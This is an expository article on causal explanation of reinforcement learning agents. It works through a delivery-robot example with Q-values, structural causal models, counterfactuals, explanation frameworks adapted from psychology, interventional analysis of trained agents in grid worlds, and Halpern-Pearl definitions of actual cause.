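# Causal explanation of reinforcement learning agents through their concepts, Q-values, motivations and goals

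## How a reinforcement learning agent decides, and what a causal explanation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. Training produces a large set of numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read them and say why the agent takes one action rather than another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field and found no agreed way of classifying them. Within this field, researchers working on causal explanation study what made an agent act as it did. In practice, they ask what would have had to be different for it to act differently.

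### States, actions and values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state, picks an action, receives a reward (a single number, which may be negative) and moves to a new state. The next state can be random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Real agents often have to act on a partial view of the state, such as a camera image.

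The running example is a delivery robot standing at a junction with a parcel. The short corridor takes 2 steps and the long corridor takes 4. The reward is −1 for each step, +10 for a delivery and −20 for a broken parcel. The floor of the short corridor is wet, so a parcel carried that way breaks with probability 0.2, and a broken parcel does not count as delivered. The state at the junction consists of the robot's position and the condition of the floor, and the two actions are "short" and "long".

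The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The robot has no discounting, i.e. γ = 1. This is a real choice and it affects behaviour. If γ were 0.5, the 10 points at the end of the long corridor would count for only 1.25, the long route would be worth −0.625 against 0.5 for the short one, and the robot would cross the wet floor. (The switch comes at a γ of about 0.72.)

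Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, defines two quantities on top of the return. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. At the junction:

Q(short) = −2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2

Q(long) = −4 + 10 = 6

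So the robot goes the long way, and the value of standing at the junction is 6.

Agents rarely work out such a sum in one go. They rely on a recursion, the Bellman equation, which ties each Q-value to the Q-values one step later. For the best possible policy it reads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. (For another fixed policy, the Q-value of the action it would take in s′ replaces the maximum.) In the long corridor, we can calculate the Q-values backwards from the door. The last step has a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9, the step before it has −1 + 9 = 8, the one before that has 7, and the first step has 6. In the short corridor, if all the risk of breakage falls on the second step, that step has a Q-value of −1 + 8 − 4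 = 3 and the first has 2.

Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this type, arrives at these numbers from experience, without knowing the probabilities. After every step it moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards what the step has just shown:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

For the second step on the wet floor, the target is 9 when the parcel survives and −21 when it breaks. With a small α, the estimate eventually hovers around their weighted average of 3.

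### Agents that compare values and agents that don't

A Q-learning agent has no separate policy. It looks up the Q-values for its state and takes the action with the largest one. While learning, it also has to try other actions, so it commonly takes a random action with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot heads into the wet corridor, which has the lower Q-value, on 5% of its trips. The correct explanation of one of those trips is the random draw, not the condition of the floor.

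Policy-based methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in small steps toward higher expected return, instead of choosing actions by comparing Q-values. Murphy lists two advantages. First, for many common types of policy, the method provably converges to a local optimum, whereas Q-learning can diverge when a neural network replaces the table of values. Second, it can handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle, without searching for the largest of infinitely many Q-values. However, the estimated direction of improvement varies a great deal from one batch of experience to the next. Many policy-based methods therefore train a second function, the critic, as a baseline for judging how good an outcome was.

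REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, learns only a policy, so an explanation has no Q-values to cite. A2C learns a policy and a state value. PPO learns a policy and an advantage, i.e. how much better an action is than what the policy gets on average from that state. Soft actor-critic does learn Q-values alongside its policy, but the policy network alone picks the action, and the critic is used only in training. If someone explains the long route by the critic's values of 6 and 2, they cite something that shaped the robot, but it remains open whether the policy network computed anything like those values at the junction.

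### Why "it had the higher Q-value" explains little

If someone asks why the robot that compares Q-values went the long way, they might be told that "long" had the higher Q-value, 6 against 2. That answer is true, and it is causal because the comparison determines the route. But the designers built the robot to take the action with the highest Q-value, so the same answer fits every action it takes, except random exploration, and doesn't distinguish this trip from any other.

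A Q-value also combines the reasons behind it into one total. A dry corridor eight steps long would have the same Q-value of 2 (−8 + 10), so a person told only "2" cannot know whether the problem with the short corridor is water or distance. Dividing the reward into named components, such as time, delivery and breakage, recovers some of this information. The 2 is also an average that no single trip returns. A trip through the short corridor returns 8 if the parcel survives and −22 if it breaks.

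The number may also be wrong, because somebody, or the learning algorithm, had to estimate the 0.2. The two routes tie at a breakage probability of 1 in 15. At that risk, a robot would still break two or more parcels in ten crossings about 14% of the time, so after ten crossings it could easily have overestimated the risk of the short corridor. The explanation "It had the higher Q-value" would be just as true of that robot.

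### A causal model of the robot

What the questioner wants is presumably something like "because the floor was wet". Structural causal models are the usual tool for stating exactly what such a claim amounts to. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out, a model is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each one from its immediate causes. The entry's own example is a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and the rest are endogenous. For the robot:

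- Wet = 1 if the floor of the short corridor is wet, 0 if it is dry (exogenous)
- Slip = 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 (exogenous)
- Q(short) = 8 − 6 × Wet
- Q(long) = 6
- Route = short if Q(short) is larger than Q(long), otherwise long
- Broken = 1 if Route = short, Wet = 1 and Slip = 1, otherwise 0
- Return = −(number of steps) + 10 × (1 − Broken) − 20 × Broken

The equation for Q(short) adds the assumption that parcels never break on a dry floor. The short corridor is then worth −2 + 10 = 8 when dry and 2 when wet.

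An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. It replaces that variable's equation with the value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. For example, mopping the floor is the intervention do(Wet = 0). It raises Q(short) to 8, and the robot takes the short route. An engineer with access to the robot's memory could instead leave the floor wet and set Q(short) to 7. The robot would again take the short route, but the floor would stay wet, because intervening on a variable does not change its causes. A remote operator could also force the robot to take the short route with the floor still wet. Q(short) would remain 2, and the expected return would be 2. In causal terms, a correct Q-value is the expected result of an intervention on the action.

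Intervening gives stronger evidence about causes than watching does. Suppose the floor is wet whenever it rains, and the caretaker turns on the lobby lights on rainy days. A log of the robot's trips would show that it takes the long corridor when the lights are on, but switching the lights by hand would not change its route, because the robot is responding to the wet floor.

The same construction works for any Markov decision process. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) write the next state as a function of the present state, the action and a noise term, and the action as the policy applied to the state. The noise term contains all the randomness in the environment, as Slip does here, so once its value is fixed, everything else is determined.

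### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is about a particular case that has already happened. Working one out means inferring the noise from what happened, making the intervention, and then recomputing everything downstream with the inferred noise. Suppose the robot took the short corridor on an exploratory trip and the parcel broke, so slip must have been 1. If the robot had gone the long way, the parcel would have arrived and the return would have been 6 instead of −22. The parcel would also have arrived if the robot had taken the short corridor with a dry floor. Before the trip, the wet floor had a one-in-five chance of breaking the parcel, but given that slip was 1, the wet corridor was certain to break it.

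That was easy because, in this model, the slip can affect the outcome in only one way. In general, Lally and colleagues point out, many different causal models fit the same decision process, and they can disagree about counterfactuals. For example, the robot might be able to hold the parcel in its left or right gripper, and on the wet floor either gripper might drop it with probability 0.2. If the robot used the left gripper and the parcel broke, models that fit this process can disagree about whether the parcel would also have broken with the right one.

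If the same bumps make both grippers fail, the gripper that wasn't used would have failed too. If the grippers fail independently, it would have held with probability 0.8. If no bump makes both fail, it would certainly have held. All three models give the same probabilities for every action, so no number of further trips, however carefully controlled, could distinguish them.

Lally and colleagues respond by computing bounds on a counterfactual probability that hold across all the compatible models. Without further assumptions, these bounds tend to be loose, sometimes spanning the whole range from 0 to 1, as they do for the grippers. So they add two assumptions, one of which, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to change only if the intervention makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Switching grippers leaves all the odds unchanged, so under this assumption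 the right gripper would have dropped the parcel too. That may be the natural answer, but it depends on the assumption, and the robot's data can neither confirm nor refute it.

Counterfactuals about the robot's choice are more reliable than counterfactuals about what happens to the parcel. Slip does not appear in the equation for Route, so we can work out that "had the floor been dry, the robot would have taken the short route" from the policy alone, without guessing about noise. Saulières calls this type of answer a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that identifies what part of the input would have to change for the agent's output to change.

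The idea behind them is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic form of a causal claim in these theories is "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". Decades of discussion have cast doubt on any such simple analysis of the actual cause of a particular event, according to the entry, but the simple version is enough for the example of a robot with two corridors and one wet floor.

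Most people who ask why an agent took an action also have an alternative in mind, called the foil. A contrastive explanation says why the agent took that action rather than the foil. If the foil is the short corridor, the robot took the long one because the short one was wet, and it would have taken the short one had it been dry. If the foil is staying at the junction, which brings no reward and no penalty, the wet floor is irrelevant. The robot moves because a delivery earns a reward of 10 and the trip incurs a penalty of only 4. The same action in the same situation can therefore have different correct explanations, which is a reason to find out what the foil is before explaining.

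### Three questions in one "why"

Even with a foil in place, "why did it do that?" can ask for three different kinds of cause.

A customer who sees the robot roll past the short corridor probably wants to know what in the situation caused it to do so. The floor was wet. We can test whether that was the cause by drying the floor, leaving the robot unchanged, and seeing which way it goes.

Somebody debugging the robot is more likely to be asking what happened inside it. The stored values were 2 for "short" and 6 for "long", and the selection rule took the larger. To test this explanation, we can leave the floor wet, change the stored value, and see whether the robot's choice changes. If the robot had only a policy network, the explanation would have to describe activity inside the network, and it is much less clear what form that explanation should take.

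An accident investigator may want to know how training made the robot this way. The designers set a penalty of 20 for a breakage and only 1 for a step, and parcels broke on the wet floor often enough for the learning algorithm to learn the risk. To check this explanation, the investigator would have to retrain the robot under other conditions. With a penalty of 4 per step, Q(short) would be −8 + 8 − 4 = −4 and Q(long) would be −16 + 10 = −6, so the retrained robot would cross the wet floor. The causal model above represents training only through the constants in the equations for the Q-values, so the investigator would need a larger model, with the reward and the training trips as variables.

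This distinction only partly matches how the research literature classifies methods. Saulières reports that an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues sorted them into three groups: those that find which features of the state affect a decision, those that point to past experience or to components of the decision process, and those that describe the policy's long-term behaviour. The first group concerns the situation, and the second partly concerns training. The third need not refer to the agent's internal workings.

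Different kinds of cause are easy to confuse because, in the simple case, all the answers mention the wet floor. Consider a second robot, which its designers trained only in weeks when the short corridor was wet. Today it takes the long corridor, just like the first, so a single trip doesn't reveal any difference between them. But the second robot would take the long corridor on a dry day too, since nothing in its training gave it a reason to tell wet from dry. "Because the floor was wet" is therefore a fair answer about its training, but "because the floor is wet" is false about today's situation, since drying the floor would not change its route.

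## The parts of an explanation: perception, disposition, goal, action and outcome

When people explain behaviour, they cite causes such as a wet floor, what somebody wanted, what mood they were in, or what sort of person they are. In *How people explain their own and others’ behavior*, Böhm and Pfister (2015) proposed the Causal Explanation Network, a model of which causes people cite for which behaviour. Three computer scientists later adapted it to reinforcement learning agents.

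### The causes people cite

The network has seven categories, which serve both for the behaviour and for its explanation:

- Goals are future states that the person is striving for.
- Temporary states include emotions, opinions and bodily states such as hunger.
- Dispositions are lasting, such as personality traits, attitudes and skills.
- Stimulus attributes are features of whatever the person is dealing with, such as the difficulty of an exam.
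- Actions are things the person does intentionally.
- Events happen to the person without anyone controlling them, such as accidents.
- Outcomes are the results, e.g. passing or failing the exam.

Thirteen rules connect the categories. Goals cause actions. Temporary states and larger goals cause goals. Dispositions, stimulus attributes and events cause temporary states. Dispositions and earlier events cause events. Anything except a goal or another outcome can cause an outcome directly. Nothing causes a disposition or a stimulus attribute, so the search for causes ends there. If Matthew carries an old lady's bag home, we can say that he wanted to help her (goal), felt sorry for her (temporary state) or is a helpful person (disposition). These explanations belong to the same causal chain, and someone who gives the last one presumably assumes the other two.

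Böhm and Pfister asked 50 psychology students to explain 20 short descriptions like this one in their own words. For 91% of the 1,000 answers, at least two of three raters agreed on one of the seven categories. The evidence for the rules is harder to judge. In the network, only goals cause actions directly, yet of the 184 explanations of actions, 60 cited a temporary state and 28 a goal. Böhm and Pfister count this as consistent with their model because a state can cause an action by way of a goal. But that standard allows almost any answer. Only explanations that cited another action or an outcome would break the rules, and students gave five of those. Better evidence for the rules is that 28 of the 39 explanations that cited a goal were for actions.

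In a second, stricter experiment, 22 students had ten seconds to think of an explanation of a prescribed type. They succeeded for more than two behaviours out of three on average when the network contains a path from cause to behaviour, compared with 0.64 out of three when it contains no path. They succeeded at least as often with remote causes as with direct ones (2.38 for causes three links away, 2.05 for causes one link away). Böhm and Pfister suggest that people often find the direct cause too obvious to mention.

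These rules describe what people say about human behaviour. Böhm and Pfister don't claim that the rules are true of that behaviour, and they write that such folk theories, taken as science, "might be completely wrong".

### From people to agents

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) turned the network into the Causal XRL Framework, where XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. The framework also has seven nodes, of which goal, action, event and outcome keep their names. Perception replaces stimulus attributes and covers the state the agent receives, any features it extracts from that state, and its beliefs about what it cannot see.

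The other two nodes have new names. "Temporary state" became "disposition", because "state" already has a meaning in reinforcement learning. A disposition here is a passing internal condition, such as a simulated emotion or a safety threshold that the agent has crossed. That left the lasting traits without a name, so Dazeley and colleagues called them "expectation", meaning what the surrounding society expects of the agent. They treat traits and expectations as essentially the same, although a trait belongs to the person and an expectation comes from other people. Clumsiness, for example, can make somebody trip, but it is hard to see which expectation would correspond to it.

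In the main causal chain, perception and expectation affect the agent's disposition, which alters its goal, which leads to an action and then an outcome. Goals can form a hierarchy, with one serving another. Events can produce an outcome on their own, as when a wheel slips, or they can change the agent's disposition and, through it, the goal, action and outcome. An explanation may skip steps and leave the listener to fill them in, as people's explanations do.

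The delivery robot from the junction example needs some additions before it can illustrate every node. Suppose it works in a hospital and has two sets of Q-values. The first comes from the old rewards. For the second, the designers removed the breakage penalty and gave the 10 points on arrival even if the parcel was broken, so the short corridor is worth 8 and the long one 6, wet or dry. The robot also stores a rule that medicines must arrive on time. When it carries a medicine due in under five minutes, it switches to an urgent mode and uses the second set of Q-values.

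| Node | Name in the Causal Explanation Network | Level | Hospital robot on one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Stimulus attribute | Zero | Medicine label, four minutes left, wet floor in the short corridor |
| Expectation | Disposition | Nth | Medicines must arrive on time |
| Disposition | Temporary state | First | Urgent mode |
| Goal | Goal | First | Arrive quickly, even with a broken parcel |
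| Action | Action | Zero | Take the short corridor |
| Event | Event | Second | A wheel slips |
| Outcome | Outcome | Zero | The medicine arrives on time, broken |

### Levels of explanation

The levels in the table come from an earlier paper by Dazeley and others, who adapted them from research on animal behaviour. A zero-order explanation treats the agent's behaviour as a reaction, describing how the input led to the output without mentioning intention. A first-order explanation gives the agent's own intention, which consists of its current goal and the disposition behind it. A second-order explanation includes the agent's predictions of what other actors intend. An Nth-order explanation covers how the agent changed its behaviour to fit what it believes others expect of it. Meta-explanation is a separate category that covers how the system produced the explanation.

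Dazeley and colleagues put events at the second order, even those that involve no other actor, such as a wheel slip, because to explain an event the agent has to compare what happened with what it had predicted. This comparison requires a model of chance or of the other actors.

They also use the levels to decide what an agent should tell people first. In their conversational model, the agent begins by checking the assumptions in the question. If someone asks why it didn't catch the ball, it checks whether it perceived a ball at all, and if it didn't, it gives that low-level answer immediately. Otherwise it starts at the highest, most general level and moves down one level each time the person remains unsatisfied. For the broken medicine, it would start with the hospital's rule, then give the slip, then the urgent mode and the goal it set, and finally the wet floor and the two Q-values. This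 order is meant to avoid giving everything at once, which participants in one study of 124 people had found mentally demanding.

Böhm and Pfister's second experiment gives this order slight support, because people found remote causes easy to produce. However, it measured what speakers can think of, and listeners may prefer something else. More recent systems tend to choose an explanation based on the user's question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes the current pattern, in which a language model matches the question to a suitable explanation method. With either approach, a well-ordered conversation can still convey the wrong cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly notes that an older conversational model by the psychologist Hilton is independent of any account of how causes are determined.

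### The simplified framework

Dazeley and colleagues knew that their framework went beyond existing research. The journal version, *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2023), adds that they did not intend to implement the framework and offered it as a set of targets for others. To review the existing work, all of which is zero-order, they used a simplified framework that has only perception, action and outcome, with a dotted arrow directly from perception to action.

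They argued that this covered most research on explaining reinforcement learning because most of it used standard agents. A standard agent has a single goal, which its designers fixed in advance. The user usually knows the goal or can work it out by watching, so there is little point in explaining it. The agent cannot change the goal, so dispositions and expectations cannot affect it. Standard methods also do not model events outside the agent's control. This describes the original delivery robot reasonably well. But their claim about "most" research rests on a narrative review that they say was not systematic.

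The full framework omits the dotted arrow, so perception affects action only through disposition and goal. This works as a guide to conversation, but as a causal model in the sense of the robot's equations, it fails even for the hospital robot. Suppose the robot is carrying an ordinary parcel, so it is not urgent and its goal is to arrive with the parcel intact. Mopping the floor still makes it switch from the long corridor to the short one. Its disposition and goal stay the same, so the floor must affect the route by some other path. Calling "use the dry corridor" a sub-goal could save the diagram, but then the goal merely restates the action. The full framework should have kept the arrow, because what an agent perceives can change how it pursues the same goal.

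### Which nodes have methods

In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues found many explanation methods that covered perception and action, but very few that covered the other causes. For goals, a few researchers had begun to compare actions by several objectives, which allows explanations such as "the other route was faster, but this one was safer". Nobody seemed to have explained an action by the agent's currently selected goal. Dazeley and colleagues knew of no method that explained a reinforcement learning agent's dispositions, the events that happened to it, or the expectations it was responding to. Researchers working on planning systems and on agents with hand-coded beliefs and desires had done more.

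The survey by Saulières, which covers papers up to 2024, is only a rough check on what has changed, because it sorts methods by whether they explain a policy (176 works), a single action (90) or a sequence of actions (13). It has no category for goals, dispositions, events or expectations, so a relevant method could easily be under another heading.

More methods now explain an agent's goals. Saulières describes a 2023 method by Luss and colleagues that groups the states an agent is likely to reach into sub-goals it seems to be pursuing. In the same year, Rietz and colleagues combined a hierarchical policy, which divides a task into sub-tasks, with separate values for each type of reward.

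For dispositions, the closest entry is still a 2020 system by Barros and colleagues. Dazeley and colleagues had already described it as an agent with a "mood" about its own performance, and had noted that it did not explain how the mood changed the agent's goal. For events, the closest is a method by Saulières and others that shows the best, worst and most probable futures after an action. It would show the hospital that a medicine might break in the wet corridor, but if one did break, it would not identify the slip as the cause. The closest work on expectations, by Kampik and colleagues, dates from 2019, and Saulières suggests only that it could be transferred to groups of cooperating agents.

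So the conversational model would have an agent begin its explanations with expectations, the level on which the survey has the least material. An agent that had to explain itself at that level would probably repeat text its designers wrote, which might not match what drives its behaviour.

### Whether the agent has a goal at all

Böhm and Pfister describe how people talk, whereas Dazeley and colleagues present each node as a process that the agent uses when deciding. This is a more basic problem than missing methods, because the original delivery robot does not use a goal, disposition or expectation when deciding. We can intervene on the floor or on a Q-value, but not on the goal, because no variable in the robot holds it. The reward expressed what the designers wanted, but it affected the robot only through training.

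Suppose the robot starts carrying towels, which don't break. A person who was told "its goal is to deliver things intact" would expect it to use the short corridor, but the robot would keep going the long way round until further training changed its Q-values. Calling the robot cautious would be just as misleading if that means a temporary state, since it has no other state to be in.

Dazeley and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a reinforcement learning agent without a model of its environment is essentially learning "a habit, rather than a goal". They consider the distinction trivial for most applications, because the agent has only one goal and the habit achieves it. They argue that the agent should have several goals it could be pursuing at any given time to make goal explanations meaningful, and they recommend existing methods for training such agents.

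They are right that "why this goal?" has no interesting answer when there was no alternative. The hospital robot also shows what several goals add. It takes the long corridor if an engineer turns off the urgent mode with the medicine still on board, and also if the engineer leaves the urgent mode on and changes only the goal. So both "because it was in a hurry" and "because it was aiming for speed" can be tested. But the distinction between habit and goal seems less trivial than they suggest, because the towels lead to a wrong prediction about a robot with a single goal.

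Giving an agent several goals does not guarantee that it uses them. Designers often feed the current goal into a policy network as an extra input. If the goal always changes together with the clock during training, the network may learn to respond to the clock and ignore the goal. The goal input would then match the robot's behaviour on every ordinary trip, but changing it by hand would not change the route. A network trained on one fixed reward might still develop something internal that works like a goal, but its behaviour alone would not justify assuming so.

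## Finding the causes of a decision by changing things

If an agent's goal and its clock always change together, observation alone can't show which one it responds to. An analyst has to change one while holding the other fixed. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind turned this idea into a general method for studying trained agents. They treated each agent as a black box and changed only its surroundings and movements, although they note that an analyst could also change its internal state.

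Déletang and colleagues use a simulator with a fixed random seed, so a run plays out the same way every time. The analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue. The analyst also writes a small structural causal model in human terms, with variables such as "the side the pill is on", and estimates its probabilities from many runs. The researchers tried this method in six small grid worlds, each with a question the analyst could not answer by observation alone.

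### Pill or floor

One world is a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand and a reward pill at the left or right end. The team trained agent A only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations. Both agents nearly always reach the pill in mazes with agent A's pairing, so their success there doesn't show whether they are following the pill or the floor.

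The causal graph has four variables: the floor F, the pill's side R, the end the agent reaches T, and a hidden common cause C that makes F and R agree. Arrows run from C to F and R, and from F and R to T. An agent that follows the pill uses the arrow from R to T, and one that follows the floor uses the arrow from F to T. The two agents behave alike as long as C makes F and R agree.

The analysts therefore picked one of the two usual mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. This cuts the arrow from C to R. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs:

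| Probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, given that the pill is on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, given that the pill is on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left after the analyst sets the pill to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right after the analyst sets the pill to the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A was following the floor. When the analysts set the floor instead, it determined agent A's direction at least 98.7% of the time and had almost no effect on agent B. (The published table has agent A going left on grass, the opposite of its described training, so somebody presumably swapped a pair of labels.)

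The difference between watching and intervening comes down to how the two floors are weighted:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Both sums run over the two floors. In the usual mazes a pill on the left always comes with sand, so sand gets all the weight in the upper sum, and agent A scores close to 1. In the lower sum, grass and sand each get a weight of one half. Agent A goes one way on grass and the other way on sand, so its score averages out at about 0.5. To calculate the lower sum, the analyst has to know what agent A does on grass with the pill on the left. That combination never occurs in the usual mazes, so the analyst can only find out by moving a pill, however long they watch the agent.

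### Leader or imitator

In another world, a blue agent and a red agent each step left or right in a corridor. One leads by choosing a direction at random. The other copies it, except that 10% of the time it takes a random step. The analyst has to find out which one is the leader, but can't tell from timing because both move at the same moment.

There are two candidate graphs, one with an arrow from blue to red and one with an arrow from red to blue. Both fit the observations equally well, because we can always split a joint probability in either direction:

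P(B, R) = P(B) × P(R | B) = P(R) × P(B | R)

If the analyst starts out thinking each agent is equally likely to be the leader, the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many steps they watch.

Pushing the red agent to the left breaks the tie. If blue is the leader, the push doesn't affect it, and it goes left with probability 0.5. If blue is the imitator, it should go left with probability 0.95, i.e. 0.9 from copying and 0.05 from random steps that happen to match. Bayes' rule then gives:

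P(blue leads | do(red left), blue goes left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue goes right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823 instead. Their numbers fit an imitator that steps the wrong way about 11% of the time, so perhaps the 10% in their description was the rate of wrong steps. Either way, blue going right is much stronger evidence that it leads than blue going left is that it follows, because a leader would match the push half the time by chance. An analyst can get stronger evidence by repeating the push. On the reported figures, five matches in a row would lower the probability that blue is the leader to about 5%.

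### Memory, generalisation, counterfactuals and pathways

The memory test uses a wide corridor with a tile at the start that indicates which way the agent should turn at the end. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both turned the right way at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the side it would later have to turn toward. When the analysts pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in only 10.7% of runs with one type of tile and 0.4% with the other. The agent with memory still succeeded in 99.6% of runs.

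To test generalisation, researchers trained two agents to collect a reward in a square room, but showed one of them rewards only in the southern part. The two would have looked equally good in tests there. When the researchers moved the reward to the north, the success rate of the agent trained only on southern rewards fell to 23%, while the other's stayed at 98.5%.

In the counterfactual case, the analysts had a single recording of an unknown agent taking a red reward when one of two gates was open. They wanted to know which reward it would have taken if the other gate had been open, and they assumed that they could not rerun it. So they trained one agent to seek red rewards and another to seek green, and supposed that the unknown agent was one of these two types. Their model gave a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red reward. They acknowledge that such questions have no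 meaningful answer without a suitable group of agents for comparison.

In the last case, which is about causal pathways, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent can fetch a key first. One agent always fetched the key. A more selective agent nearly always fetched it when the door was closed, but only about half the time when it was open. To measure how much the door affects the reward through the key, the analysts combined the door's effect on fetching the key with the key's effect on the reward. They got 0.234 for the selective agent and 0.001 for the other. These values correctly show which agent responds to the door, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The formula averages the key's effect over open and closed doors, so it gives the selective agent a 74% chance of the reward when the door is open, although the agent actually succeeded 99.5% of the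 time.

All six cases are demonstrations in tiny worlds, with agents whose training the team had arranged. With an unfamiliar agent, the hard part is thinking of the right thing to change, because the misleading feature won't always be as visible as grass in a maze. Déletang and colleagues write that the work can be very labour-intensive and that it is unclear how to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals.

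### The cause of a single decision

Probabilities over 1,000 runs describe a tendency, but someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long corridor this morning wants the actual cause, meaning what brought about that particular choice. The simplest test is whether the robot would have chosen differently but for the supposed cause. If the floor had been dry, the robot would have taken the short corridor, so the wet floor is a but-for cause of the long route.

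The size of the risk is also a cause of the decision, since the two routes tie when the probability of breakage is 1 in 15. On a slightly damp floor where one parcel in 20 broke, the robot would have taken the short corridor.

The but-for test fails when there are two sufficient reasons. Suppose the hospital puts up a warning sign in the short corridor, and the robot loses 5 points for passing it. Then Q(short) = 8 − 6 × Wet − 5 × Sign, and Q(long) is still 6:

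| Floor | Sign | Q(short) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Yes | −3 | Long |
| Dry | Yes | 3 | Long |
| Wet | No | 2 | Long |
| Dry | No | 8 | Short |

Drying the floor alone doesn't change the robot's route, and neither does taking down the sign alone. By the but-for test, then, neither the wet floor nor the sign is a cause, even though the robot would take the short corridor if both were gone.

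The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by letting us run the test under changed circumstances. There are several versions of their definition. The one used here is from 2005, as set out by Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*. A fact is a weak cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

1. The fact and the event both actually occurred.
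2. There is a contingency, meaning a set of other variables with chosen values, under which changing the fact prevents the event.
3. If we leave the fact as it was, the event still occurs when we put all or any part of that contingency in place. It must also still occur if we hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

An actual cause is a weak cause with no smaller part that is also a weak cause. Under this definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, so the analyst has to treat the water and the sign as endogenous.

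The contingency for the wet floor is "no sign". Without the sign, the robot takes the short corridor if the floor is dry. If the floor is wet, it takes the long corridor with or without the sign. So the wet floor is an actual cause. The sign is one too, by the same reasoning with a dry floor as the contingency. The wet floor and the sign together are a weak cause but not an actual cause, because each is enough on its own.

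A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of variables in the smallest contingency that makes the decision depend on that cause. Before the sign went up, the water needed no contingency and had a responsibility of 1. Now the water and the sign each have 1/2. The measure counts changes but ignores their size, so a sign with a 500-point penalty for passing it would also get 1/2.

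What counts as a cause sometimes depends on the version of the definition. Imagine a robot that ignores water when it carries towels but not when it carries breakable parcels. It is carrying towels, the floor is wet, the sign is up, and it goes the long way because of the sign. Halpern and Pearl's original version from 2001 only requires that the robot still goes the long way on a wet floor when the whole contingency is in place. We could then choose the contingency "breakable parcel and no sign", under which the water decides the route, and the wet floor would count as a cause. The 2005 version rules this out because it requires the same result when only part of the contingency is in place. If we take down the sign but leave the towels on board, the robot takes the short corridor despite the water.

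Halpern revised the definition again in 2015, so that a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. With a breakable parcel, a wet floor and the sign, the cause is then the water and the sign together, and each is only part of a cause. The robot's behaviour is the same under all three definitions, but whether "because the floor was wet" is a complete answer depends on the definition.

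### Searching for causes in a planning calculation

With two variables, we can check every case by hand. Nashed and colleagues automated the search for agents that plan, which means that they calculate their policy from a known model of the probabilities and rewards. The structural causal model they build represents this calculation. (Action influence models, another use of structural causal models, instead describe how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.)

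The method uses two separate models. In the first, the possible causes are the features of the current state, such as the robot's position or the condition of the floor, and the policy stays fixed. In the second, the possible causes are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of states. The second model's equations are the Bellman recursion, so it recalculates the best action after every change. The first model also works for a neural network, but a network has no explicit rewards or probabilities to change.

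Searching the rewards can be useful because it can find causes that people wouldn't guess. When there is no sign, the step cost is a but-for cause of the delivery robot going the long way, because at anything above 3 points per step it would take the short corridor. Most people would probably guess that the cause is the 20-point penalty for a breakage, but the penalty is not a but-for cause. If it were 0, Q(short) would be −2 + 8 = 6, which is only a tie, and the robot would still go the long way. The penalty is still an actual cause, with a responsibility of 1/2, because if each step cost 2 points, the robot would go the long way with the penalty and the short way without it.

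Nashed and colleagues search larger problems by arranging the variables in layers, with the action at one end and the most distant rewards at the other. Their exact algorithm works backwards from the action. It finds the sets of variables in the nearest layer that caused the action, then the sets in the next layer that caused those, and so on. It can remove variables with no relevant path to the action before searching, and a further step afterwards discards any set that contains a smaller cause.

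The method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps and variables with a limited number of values. If the agent can return to earlier states indefinitely, the graph contains loops, and the method must cut the graph off after some number of steps and delete some connections. To look further ahead, it can instead follow only the few future states that contribute most to the current value, but this is a heuristic and no longer fits the definition of a cause.

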